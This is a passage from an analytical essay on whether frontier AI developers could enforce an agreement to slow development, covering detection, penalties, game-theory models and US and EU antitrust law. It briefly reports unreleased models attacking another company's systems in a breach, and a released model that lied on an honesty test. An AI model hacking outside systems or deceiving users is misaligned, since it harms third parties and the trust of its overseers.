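All these sources can miss a company that stops releasing models but keeps developing them. OpenAI provided an example this autumn. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Whether the later model was a repaired version of the earlier one or a separate project, the company had plainly kept working, but someone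 who followed only its releases would have seen no sign of that work in October.

The difference between internal and public models now appears to be large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they were selling, and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

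Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and worried people have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But some evidence is public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind the Hugging Face breach.

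Such results show that a company has a strong model months before customers can test it. But outsiders learned of the mathematical results because the companies wanted them to, and they learned of the breach because the models had attacked somebody else's systems. A developer hiding a forbidden model would publish nothing about it and keep it disconnected from the internet.

A firm that kept a model above the cap unreleased could still profit from it by using it to speed up research or to write training data for a smaller model that complies with the cap. Mills reports that some people see a future in which companies keep their most capable models internal and instead sell products for business, science and mathematics. Rivals would see the revenue but could not test the model that produced it.

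An agreement to delay releases could therefore make a compute cap harder to police. Members could easily check the delay, but while it lasted they would lose the evidence that new models provide about one another's training. Rivals who relied on releases would have no chance of catching a cheater that never released its model, whereas the earlier example required an 11% chance per quarter.

A pause on releases would also leave some danger in place. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson cited delays in pretraining a recent model as evidence that Anthropic would hold back. Outsiders can confirm that no new model has been released, but they have to take the company's word that training was delayed.

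Members could narrow this gap by sending the monitor a short private notice of when they began training any model above an agreed size, when training ended and when staff first used the model for research. A member that lied would have to keep its false dates consistent with its filings in Europe, its cloud provider's bills and what any embedded evaluators saw. No law or known agreement currently requires such a notice.

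### Who would find out about a breach

The table is based on the laws and voluntary arrangements in place in December 2026, plus the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. It excludes leaks and physical methods of finding large data centres.

| Deviation | Who outside could see it | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model before the agreed date | The public | The model itself, on the same day |
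| Removing a promise from a published safety framework | The public | The new text and the reasons for it, within 30 days |
| Breaking the cap with a model that goes on sale | The public, but only roughly | An estimate after release that could be wrong by a factor of 3 to 31 |
| Training a model for the EU market with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations during a pause | Only a government | A notice to the European Commission, due within two weeks |
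| Using a new model for research during a waiting period | Only a government or evaluator, and only in part | A risk summary up to three months later, or whatever the evaluators' access covers |
| Spending too much compute on capabilities research | Nobody | Nothing, since Anthropic cancelled METR's check and no law requires the figures |
| Distilling a permitted model from a hidden one that broke the cap | Nobody | A good small model with an innocent explanation |
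| Breaking the cap with a model that never leaves the company | Nobody, unless evaluators have access to it | Nothing, or an unexplained improvement in the company's other products |

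## Which penalties would deter a cheating developer

A cartel usually punishes cheating by ending the cooperation. In a safety cartel, every member would go back to unrestricted training. In theory, this threat seems strong enough to deter cheating. In the base example, a firm is worth 100 if it complies and 40 if it is stuck in a race, so members need only an 11% chance per quarter of catching a breach to deter it.

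But the honest members would also fall from 100 to 40, and they would bring back the accident risk they had agreed to reduce. People outside the companies would bear most of that risk, though they had broken no promise. A developer thinking of cheating might therefore expect its rivals to complain, accept an apology and carry on, much as the sugar refiners did.

### Whether members would really race again

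Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, starting from Amodei's September proposal. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

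The outcome depends on λ, the rate at which disaster threatens while the firms race:

| Risk of disaster, λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing. No threat can hold both firms to the pace of safety research |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | A safe pace, even without a threat |

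In the middle band, a return to racing is a believable threat, because a firm whose rival races does best by racing too. Above the upper limit, the threat is not believable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Members would not need the threat there, since each would hold back to protect its own profits. The model therefore partly answers the objection that nobody would carry out such a self-destructive punishment, because firms would carry it out when the agreement depends on it.

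Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models until they deploy them. The safe pace then survives only if the hidden period is short enough. To see how short, take a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, and suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by about 7% a quarter and lowers its rival's by about 3.5%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead of it the firms are. Their formula then gives these limits:

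| Chance of disaster per quarter while ahead of safety research | Longest hidden period the agreement survives |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | None |
| 2.1% | 2.5 quarters |
| 2.4% | 5.6 quarters |
| 2.8% | 10 quarters |
| 3.1% | 17 quarters |
| Above 3.5% | Any |

The limits are probably too generous, because in this version a developer earns nothing from a hidden model until it deploys the model. A real developer could use the model for research from the first day.

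Small differences in the risk also change the result completely, and the model assumes that both firms know the risk. Real developers disagree about it. The member most worried about a disaster would be the least willing to punish cheating by racing, so a less worried rival would have little to fear from that member. A safety cartel probably needs the less worried rival as a member most.

As a milder penalty, members could require a caught cheater to wait for the others to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is ahead may pause while the other races, and both return to the safe pace once they are level. The citric acid cartel had a similar remedy, in which members that had sold too much bought from the others. In a safety cartel, however, everyone would end up at the level the cheater had reached by breaking the rules. In the model, the leader refuses to wait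 if safety research is too far behind.

Catching up could be dangerous too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simple race game took more risks with safety. The result is only suggestive, because the game was short, each player risked only its own losses, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

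### Why firms race when everyone loses

A firm might race even if it expected the race to end badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays its AGI.

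When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and the danger rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Having more firms therefore makes the threat to resume racing more believable and carrying it out more dangerous.

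In the same model, a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors should then slow down as well. But each firm makes its choices only once, so the model doesn't show what would stop a firm from dropping its commitment a year later.

In the model, a firm with fewer resources always moves more slowly, so taking away a cheater's computing power would slow it down. In a market with few firms, however, this penalty may also lead the cheater to cut safety work so far that whatever it eventually builds is more dangerous.

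### A lead that could settle the contest

The base example assumes that the others can still punish a cheater when they find out. Suppose instead that a quarter of undetected cheating gives the firm a 10% chance of a decisive lead worth 400, four times the value of complying. If it does not get the lead, it goes back to complying. Members then need a detection probability q that satisfies:

**100 ≥ 16 + 0.9[40q + (1 − q)(0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 100)]**

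The left side is the value of complying. The 16 on the right is the cheater's profit for the quarter. The cheater's future is worth 40 if the others catch it and an average of 130 if they do not. The right side simplifies to 133 − 81q, so q has to be at least 41% instead of 11%. If the decisive lead were worth 1,000, q would have to be 64%.

Members could make up for weak detection by charging a cheater an extra penalty when they catch it. A penalty of 240 would bring the required probability of detection back down to 11%. But 240 is six years of a compliant firm's profit, and far more than the caught firm would have left. The owners of a bankrupt company can walk away, so most firms can lose no more than their whole value. With that as the punishment, members would still need a 28% chance of detection. A penalty of 240 could deter only a firm with other businesses to lose, such as Google,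 or executives who personally faced prison.

A fine could also replace the return to racing. If members fined the cheater and then kept to the agreement, the caught firm's future would be worth 100 minus the fine:

| Chance of catching a breach each quarter | Fine needed if members also go back to racing | Fine needed if the agreement continues |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 240 | 300 |
| 20% | 93 | 153 |
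| 41% | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 0 | 31 |
| 90% | 0 | 11 |

Members with good monitoring would not have to threaten a race, because at 90% detection a fine slightly above one quarter's profit is enough to deter cheating. If monitoring is poor, the penalties needed are larger than any firm could pay.

The last column applies only if the cheater loses the benefit of its secret work once the others catch it. A fine alone would leave the cheater with the forbidden model, so the agreement would have to require the cheater to delete the model or lock it away. Monitors would have to confirm that the cheater had done so and had not kept a copy or a smaller model distilled from the original.

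### Penalties that fall on the cheater alone

Penalties aimed at one firm spare the honest members and don't restart the race. They differ mainly in who could impose them and how quickly:

| Penalty | Who would impose it | How fast | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | A neutral body that holds it | Days after a ruling | As large as the members choose |
| Contract damages | A court or arbitrator | Months or years | Roughly the losses that rivals can prove |
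| Loss of chips or cloud access | Suppliers or a government | Days for rented chips | Very large for a firm that rents most of its compute |
| Lost government contracts | A government | Weeks or months | Depends on the firm's public business |
| Fines | A regulator or court | Months or years | Often trivial for the largest developers |
| Blocked release | A government | Days | Large, but internal use can continue |
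| Damage to reputation | Customers, staff and investors | Uncertain | Apparently small so far |
| Exclusion from shared projects | The other members | At the next project | Depends on what the members share |

Penalties deter better when they come quickly, because an impatient firm gives little weight to a punishment years away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the shared danger and the contest between rivals. A large fine that arrives late does little to counter impatience.

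A deposit is the most promising penalty that members could set up themselves, because the neutral body would already hold the money when the dispute began. However, no developer could set aside enough cash. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If that valuation corresponds to the 100 in the example, a fine of 11 is about $150 billion and a fine of 31 is about $430 billion. A developer could instead agree in advance to issue new shares to a trust if an arbitrator found a breach, which would cost its owners 11% or 31% of the company without requiring cash.

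The fine should not go to the rivals, because they would then profit from every accusation, including false ones. With a fine of 31 and a 5% false alarm rate, false alarms would also cost an honest member, on average, about 1.5 of its 10 in profit each quarter. The neutral body should therefore release the deposit only after an inspection has confirmed the breach.

Contract damages are a weaker deterrent. American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages to punish a breach rather than to compensate for it, and rivals would struggle to prove their losses from a secret training run. A court would also refuse to enforce an agreement that violated antitrust law.

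Cutting off computing power would hurt a company that rents its chips more than any other penalty on the list. It would stop the forbidden training, but it could also stop the company from serving its customers, so suppliers would do better to restrict only large training jobs. Developers that own their chips would be barely affected at first. Google and SpaceXAI could therefore cheat at less risk than Anthropic or OpenAI, and an agreement that relied on this penalty would treat its members very unequally. Suppliers would also lose revenue by imposing it, and a joint refusal to supply a competitor raises antitrust problems.

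Governments can act quickly when they want to, as the US government did when it took two Anthropic models off the market in June. Blocking a release works well against a member that breaks an agreed release delay, but a firm that breaks a speed limit on research can accept the ban, use the model internally and still get most of what it wanted.

California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation and far too small to matter. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, which a large company would notice. Both laws punish only breaches of their own rules, so a cartel member that broke only a private promise to slow down might owe nothing.

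Reputation has some effect on hiring. Amodei writes in his November essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account flatters his own company, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that depends on a small number of researchers. It would deter cheating only if staff learned of the breach.

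Members could also make the agreement worth staying in. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for developers to share computing power and data, and charges them a fee to cover the extra catastrophic risk from faster progress. In the model, developers deal honestly with the intermediary because it could exclude them from profitable deals later. The others would lose little by imposing this penalty. It would not deter a firm that expected a secret lead to be worth more than all future deals. The deals would also speed up the work that a safety cartel is meant to slow.

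### The White House accord and three bills in Congress

The nearest thing to a joint commitment among American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports most of its text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

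- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

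The accord creates a way to discover that a company's controls have failed, but the findings go to the company's own board. It has no provision for telling the other signatories and no sanction for a company that ignores its auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Nvidia could in principle enforce the accord by refusing to sell chips to a company that broke it, but the text gives Nvidia no such role.

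The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei's description is more accurate on enforcement.

Congress could supply what the accord lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

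| | What it asks of developers | Who enforces it | Main power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | New regulator | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | New regulator | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow | New regulator | Blocking models, with liability for what they do unintentionally to third parties |

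The SAFE AI draft comes closest to enforcing a safety cartel's restraint, because it covers the speed of development as well as releases. Its liability rule would help less with this, because a developer that trained in secret and caused no harm would owe nothing. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

None of these bills would make a private agreement enforceable. The government would enforce its own rules, and members could rely on those rules only where they matched what the members had promised one another. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, the regulator could refuse approval, but a developer would not need approval for a forbidden model that it kept internal.

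### What companies did when earlier promises became costly

Voluntary promises without penalties have a poor record in AI. When seven companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact plan for how the government could hold them accountable. Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, said the government would use every lever it had but that legislation was also needed.

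At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading American developers promised to write safety frameworks and keep to them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what followed. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on this subject, so her selection leans towards failures, but the cases are specific.

xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%.

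In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as high capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks the rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators found the wording unambiguous.

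That same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and cited safety evaluations of an earlier model. It later said it had done further tests. Gallagher infers from the timing of Google's next release that customers spent a week using an unannounced model.

Anthropic's case is the most relevant to a safety cartel. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think the company had given in to it.

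Karnofsky's point about promises also applies to penalties. The more a finding would harm a company, the harder its staff will look for a reason not to reach it. A safety cartel with severe penalties would therefore need outsiders to make the findings, and would do better with rules that leave little room for interpretation.

Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. That reading supports a joint agreement, which would at least remove the excuse that rivals were not holding back. But the Seoul promises were joint, and Gallagher identifies no penalty for xAI when it missed its deadline. Anthropic's retreat did not visibly hurt it with investors either. Seven months later, according to Basu, its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

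Some evidence supports the other side. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for its mission, and the company has recently delayed a training run and the release of new models. In each case, though, Anthropic set the terms itself and could change them when it stood to lose more.

### Developers that members cannot punish

A developer outside the agreement has broken no promise, so members have no deposit to keep or contract to enforce. Chinese companies are also beyond the reach of most American regulators. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to restrain, because nobody can recall a model after release.

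New entrants can also come from inside the United States. Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A model like this can take customers from members that are holding back even if it doesn't lead the field.

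How far behind the outsiders must be depends on how quickly members can catch one another. Suppose that each quarter there is a chance h that outsiders draw level, after which the agreement collapses and every member earns 4 instead of 10. Like an unknown end date, this lowers the discount factor. With the other numbers from the base example, an agreement with a detection lag of L quarters survives if:

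**[0.9(1 − h)]<sup>L</sup> ≥ 0.5**

The average time the outsiders need to catch up is 1/h quarters. That time also depends on how much the members slow down, since a six-month lead disappears in six months if they stop completely and outsiders keep going at full speed. If the members move at half the outsiders' speed, the lead lasts a year. Putting the two together gives the deepest slowdown that the agreement could survive:

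| Detection lag | Average time outsiders must need to catch up | Slowest pace with a six-month lead | Slowest pace with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 7 months | 11% of the outsiders' speed | A complete pause |
| 2 quarters | 14 months | 57% | 14% |
| 3 quarters | 25 months | 76% | 53% |
| 4 quarters | 46 months | 87% | 74% |
| 6 quarters | 25 years | 98% | 96% |

Without outsiders, the agreement in this example held when breaches took six quarters to detect. With outsiders six months behind, members with that detection lag could sustain almost no slowdown, while members who could catch a breach within one quarter could come close to a full pause. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American leaders, so the column for a six-month lead is probably more realistic. The calculation leaves out that outsiders learn from the leaders' models and publications,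 so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did, which would help the members.

Governments can lengthen the lead by slowing outsiders. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in such centres abroad without importing them.

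The effect could be large. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If all outsiders slowed to half speed, members could do the same and keep their full lead.

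The rule does nothing about Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips or models that people have already downloaded, and it does not restrain an American entrant such as Amazon. Officials also have to find out who is really renting the computing power, which is difficult if a Chinese company uses an intermediary. The members do not control the rule either, so a government could suddenly shorten their lead by relaxing it in a trade deal.

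The alternative is to bring the outsiders in. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China alongside strict export controls, and his November essay welcomes a hotline for the American and Chinese governments to report AI incidents. But Trump has rejected calls for such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). While that remains the American position, any member that wants to leave a safety cartel can point to a Chinese rival that never joined, and the other members will find it hard to dispute that excuse.

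## How antitrust law treats the monitoring and the penalties

Members of a safety cartel would have to make firm promises, tell one another about failed tests, let monitors in and punish anyone who cheated. These measures would also help a court establish that competitors had agreed to hold back. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this the main problem, because the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A safety cartel could not hide its agreement by keeping no records, as a price cartel can try to do, because its members would then be unable to verify compliance.

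### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a firm that slows down on its own does not break it. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without asking whether a particular agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

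A pause or a compute cap looks most like a restriction on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. It made an exception for industries in which competitors must agree on some restraints for the product to exist, such as college football, where teams cannot play without common rules. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would struggle to qualify. The NCAA did qualify, but the Court still struck down its limits on televised games under the rule of reason.

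The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, and it shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general can also sue, as can private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each lost $12 because better models arrived late, their losses would total $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. They could collect the whole sum from any one member of the cartel, and that member could not make the others pay a share.

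The prospect of such lawsuits would make the agreement less stable. If each member in the base example expected legal costs of 3 a quarter while the agreement lasted, the agreement could withstand a detection lag of at most three quarters, down from six.

American courts have also objected to private policing in itself. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild, partly because it acted as a kind of private government. The designers could not defend themselves by arguing that copying was wrong. A safety cartel with inspectors, an arbitrator and forfeitable deposits would look similar, although it would not have to boycott anyone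 outside the agreement.

The Court took a similar view of the Sugar Institute in 1936. It objected less to the refiners' habit of announcing prices in advance than to the steps they took to hold one another to those prices.

### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which developers stop work after a failed safety test.

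Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because each developer decides for itself and nobody makes a commitment. Tacit coordination is also generally lawful under section 1. But the developers could not then give one another inspection rights or agree on penalties, so they would have to rely on public evidence.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if no rival accepts it, under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to tell its only rival the terms on which it would stop competing on price. In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did the same. This was also a conditional offer to rivals, but it concerned safety rather than prices, and no agency is known to have challenged it.

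A contract between developers is the riskiest version because it would commit them to limiting research and the supply of models, and a court might hold such an agreement illegal per se.

In the third version, each developer signs only with a shared auditor, so no contract links the rivals directly. Felstead finds this easier to defend but not safe, because one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. An independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion would strengthen the case for applying the rule of reason. Letting the developers vote on results or penalties would weaken that case, because the restraint would again look like their joint decision.

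In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, and developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

It can be hard to tell acting alone from agreeing. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

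### Whether safety is a defence

Members of a safety cartel would want to argue that their restraint protects the public. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public safety.

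The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided in the Act that competition produces better results, and judges could not exempt an industry because its members thought competition too dangerous. Even under the rule of reason, a court considers how an agreement affects competition and doesn't weigh that effect against other benefits to society.

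Developers who said that racing makes them neglect safety would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. Felstead suggests that a court might still treat frontier AI differently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. The harm to outsiders is the weaker distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a stronger one, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on scale.

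A better argument would be that the restraint improves the product. Businesses might buy more AI if they trusted a common safety test, and a court could count the added sales as a benefit to competition. This argument could justify an agreement on how to test models, and perhaps one not to sell a model until it passed. It would not easily justify a general limit on the pace of development, because that would slow progress whether or not any particular model was unsafe.

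### Two cases about restraining technology

Competition authorities have twice pursued carmakers for holding back technology together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had suppressed competition in pollution controls since 1953. The companies had agreed to share their pollution-control patents without royalties, which might have spread the technology faster. But according to the government, they had also agreed that none would introduce the equipment before the others.

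The complaint alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit a fume-reducing device to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although some were willing to fit it a year earlier. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from four outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls to the 1966 models. The outside suppliers thus exposed the delay and helped to end it. The carmakers settled later in 1969 by accepting a consent decree, a court order they agreed to without admitting wrongdoing. It barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of unpublished technical information.

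In July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from these companies and Daimler met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The companies also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made that possible. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based purely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers.

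The carmakers held back equipment that would have protected the public, whereas a safety cartel would hold back models that might endanger it. That difference should matter to an official deciding whether to prosecute, and perhaps to a judge. But both cases rested on the idea that firms should compete to improve their technology, and a safety cartel would limit that competition. The European case also shows that technical meetings between engineers can amount to a cartel when they remove each firm's uncertainty about what its rivals will do.

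Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. American law also offers leniency to the first member of a secret cartel that confesses. A developer that wanted to race could therefore report a secret safety agreement, avoid criminal prosecution and leave its rivals to face the consequences. The members could prevent this by announcing the agreement, but that would alert the authorities to it.

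EU law otherwise differs a little from American law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. It exempts agreements that improve products or promote progress, if they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Developers might find it easier to cite safety benefits under this exception than under the *Engineers* decision, but an agreement that bound every leading developer could leave too little competition to qualify. The Commission can also fine the monitor, as it did with AC-Treuhand. Its antitrust chief appears unlikely to welcome a slowdown agreed between rivals, judging by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

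### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

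The plaintiffs' main evidence is Amodei's public essay and the favourable public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day. They also argue that the coordination began to form earlier, and cite the July statement by AI company employees. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, lobby for regulation or ask for an antitrust exemption.

This evidence looks weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than telephone companies behaving alike, and required facts that suggest an actual agreement. As of 18 September, none of the four AI companies had promised a particular pace. The July statement asked the government to act, and American law generally protects joint lobbying. Altman had said that OpenAI could begin safety work without waiting for an exemption, but that was not a promise to slow down.

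But companies can form an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict cheap showings of their films. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal. They went on to impose restrictions, and the Court inferred a conspiracy. Plaintiffs suing the AI companies can point to a public proposal and favourable replies, but they would also need to show that the companies acted on the proposal together. A court might be more willing to infer an agreement if several developers adopted waiting periods of the same length.

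No ruling in the case is publicly known. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case shows how quickly a real agreement would attract lawsuits. A signed contract with inspection reports would also give plaintiffs the proof that this complaint lacks.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let developers discuss a slowdown, but it would not necessarily protect the slowdown itself, and it would be even less likely to protect inspections and fines. The request seems to have grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow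 a coordinated slowdown.

The administration's term refers to a moat, which in business means something that protects a company from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

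Critics outside the government have also attacked the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses it as a ruse but still proposes a way to structure safety talks. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Even if the leader sincerely fears the technology, it can profit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its present place.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of antitrust specialists opposed a formal exemption, but many thought the agencies should explain what they would allow. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another said that the *Engineers* decision arguably prevents agencies from trading competition for safety, and that accepting one such trade would invite many others. The panelists were anonymous and chose between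 two framings, so their arguments are useful but their answers don't measure opinion across the profession.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is a well-known example of the problem with standards that the panellist warned about. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to attend a fire safety association's meeting and vote against plastic pipes, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel pipe makers could be liable, even though they had followed the association's voting rules and said that plastic was a fire hazard. A safety cartel could misuse its rules in a similar way, for example by setting tests that suited its members' models and excluded open-weight ones.

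In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but an agreed speed limit with penalties is a much harder case.

### Lawful routes

The available routes differ in how much of a safety cartel they could protect:

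| Route | Monitoring | Penalties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if the request describes it | Only if the request includes them, which makes approval less likely | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
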